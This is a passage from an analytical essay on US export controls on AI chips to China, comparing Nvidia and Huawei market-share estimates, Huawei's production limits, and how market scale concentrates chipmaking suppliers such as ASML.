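Chinese companies have taken a large part of the market, although estimates of how much vary widely. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before the controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), which includes Huang's figure, also gives estimates by the brokerage firm Bernstein, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC.

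| Source of estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | 95% | – |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | 8% | 50% |

IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier. That count is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's forecast, or with the BIS chief's statement in July that very few H200s had arrived. Most of the chips IDC counted were presumably other models.

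Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, offsetting roughly half of Nvidia's decline of about 530,000. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had 7 percent of the market and Cambricon had 5 percent. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

Huawei's share of chips overstates its share of computing power. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and predicted that they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. McGuire calculated that, even on very generous assumptions about its output, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026.

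McGuire attributes the shortfall to limited manufacturing capability and a shortage of memory. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the equipment for anything more advanced than a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it didn't have enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei may also be using up old stock, since TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for it in 2023 and 2024.

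IDC's later count fits McGuire's production forecasts fairly well. Huawei shipped chips at an annual rate of about 1.1 million in the first half of 2026, close to McGuire's median forecast of one million and well below his generous forecast of two million. The US Commerce Department's forecast was less accurate. It said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Huawei alone shipped more than that in six months. Some of those chips may have come from the TSMC stock.

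DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an Nvidia H100. If that held for all 572,000 chips, they would equal some 340,000 H100s, or only about 2 percent of the computing capacity reaching the world market in 2026. That share can look negligible in a commercial race. But it would also be enough for three clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size that might worry Washington most, so it can look decisive if the aim is to keep China below a fixed amount of computing capacity.

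Some analysts are more impressed by Huawei than McGuire is. ABC News reports that its Ascend 950 series is, by some measures, roughly comparable to the H200. McGuire expects no Huawei chip to beat the H200 on processing performance or memory bandwidth before the end of 2027. Huawei also connects thousands of weaker chips into large clusters. Chinese demand still exceeds supply, and companies may buy Huawei's chips because they can't get enough better ones. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia keeps its lead in the most demanding work.

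### Controls or industrial policy

Critics of the controls blame them for this growth. ABC News reports that Chinese firms have rushed to become self-sufficient since 2019, when the United States began cutting Huawei off from advanced chips. China was already subsidising its chip industry, and had set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014. But Chinese AI developers kept buying from Nvidia, which suggests that subsidies alone would not have persuaded them to switch to Chinese chips, at least not so soon.

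Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry regardless. It built world-leading solar panel and battery industries without anyone refusing to sell it those goods. In 2026 Beijing also kept most H200s out of the mainland after Washington had agreed to their sale. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes the shift to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips, and its requirement that Chinese companies get approval to import Nvidia's.

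Beijing's behaviour in 2026 is weaker evidence for the defenders than it seems. The United States could not win back its enrichment customers after 1978 either, so Nvidia's failure to recover doesn't show that the earlier refusals had no effect. Beijing's import restrictions are also partly a response to the controls, and they give Chinese chipmakers some protection against Nvidia's return.

Both causes may have been necessary. Suppose that entry costs $90 billion, denied sales support $70 billion of investment and the Chinese state contributes $40 billion. Neither source is enough alone, so each side would be right that the industry would not exist without the cause it emphasises.

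When the United States refuses to sell China chips, it raises Q and so the reward for new Chinese suppliers, while refusing to sell chipmaking equipment and memory raises F, their cost of entry. McGuire's evidence that the controls work mostly concerns F. This suggests selling China chips but withholding chipmaking equipment, which would leave Chinese entrants with fewer customers and the same obstacles. Huang's case for wide sales is close to this.

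The drawback of selling the chips is that China gets the computing power immediately. McGuire calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Washington has to weigh that against the benefit of a weaker Chinese chip industry later, which Beijing can reduce by limiting imports. Selling is probably the wrong choice for a government that mainly fears what Chinese AI developers could do in the next two or three years.

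### Concentration through scale

Large demand can also make a control easier to maintain, because it pays for production so costly and specialised that only a few companies can do it. A government with those companies' cooperation can restrict the whole market.

A market with total yearly sales of M can support roughly mM/(rF) equal-sized suppliers. With $20 billion of sales, an entry cost of $20 billion, and the same margin and discount rate as before, it can support four. If sales double and the entry cost stays the same, it can support eight. But the economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that companies in some industries compete by spending more on research as their market grows. If that spending doubles the entry cost too, the market can still support only four.

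More than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. All three depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing them. In 2012 its three largest customers promised €1.38 billion towards its research, from money they had earned selling chips for ordinary computers and phones. Without that large lawful market, ASML's machines would probably not exist, and Washington would lack one of its best means of slowing China's progress in chipmaking.

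Nuclear dual-use goods have many more suppliers than advanced chips do. Sastry and colleagues give a figure of 6 to 59 makers for each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, which includes machine tools and vacuum equipment that many kinds of factories also need. Starting to make pumps costs far less than starting to make advanced chips. If the number of suppliers determined how long controls last, the chip controls would last longer than the nuclear ones.

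A single supplier offers less protection than this comparison suggests. Denied Chinese demand could support investment many times ASML's €6 billion, so money is not the main obstacle to a Chinese competitor. The competitor would also need the specialised suppliers and experience that ASML built up over those 17 years, though it could probably go faster because it already knows that the method works.

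A cheaper process can also end the concentration, as it did in enrichment. The American plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which took so much electricity that only very large plants were economical. Centrifuges used about 5 percent as much. The NSSM 209 Study Group noted in 1974 that they could be economical at a smaller scale and might let several independent companies compete. Urenco entered the market with a capacity of about one million SWU a year, a ninth that of the $3 billion plant that American companies had hesitated to build.
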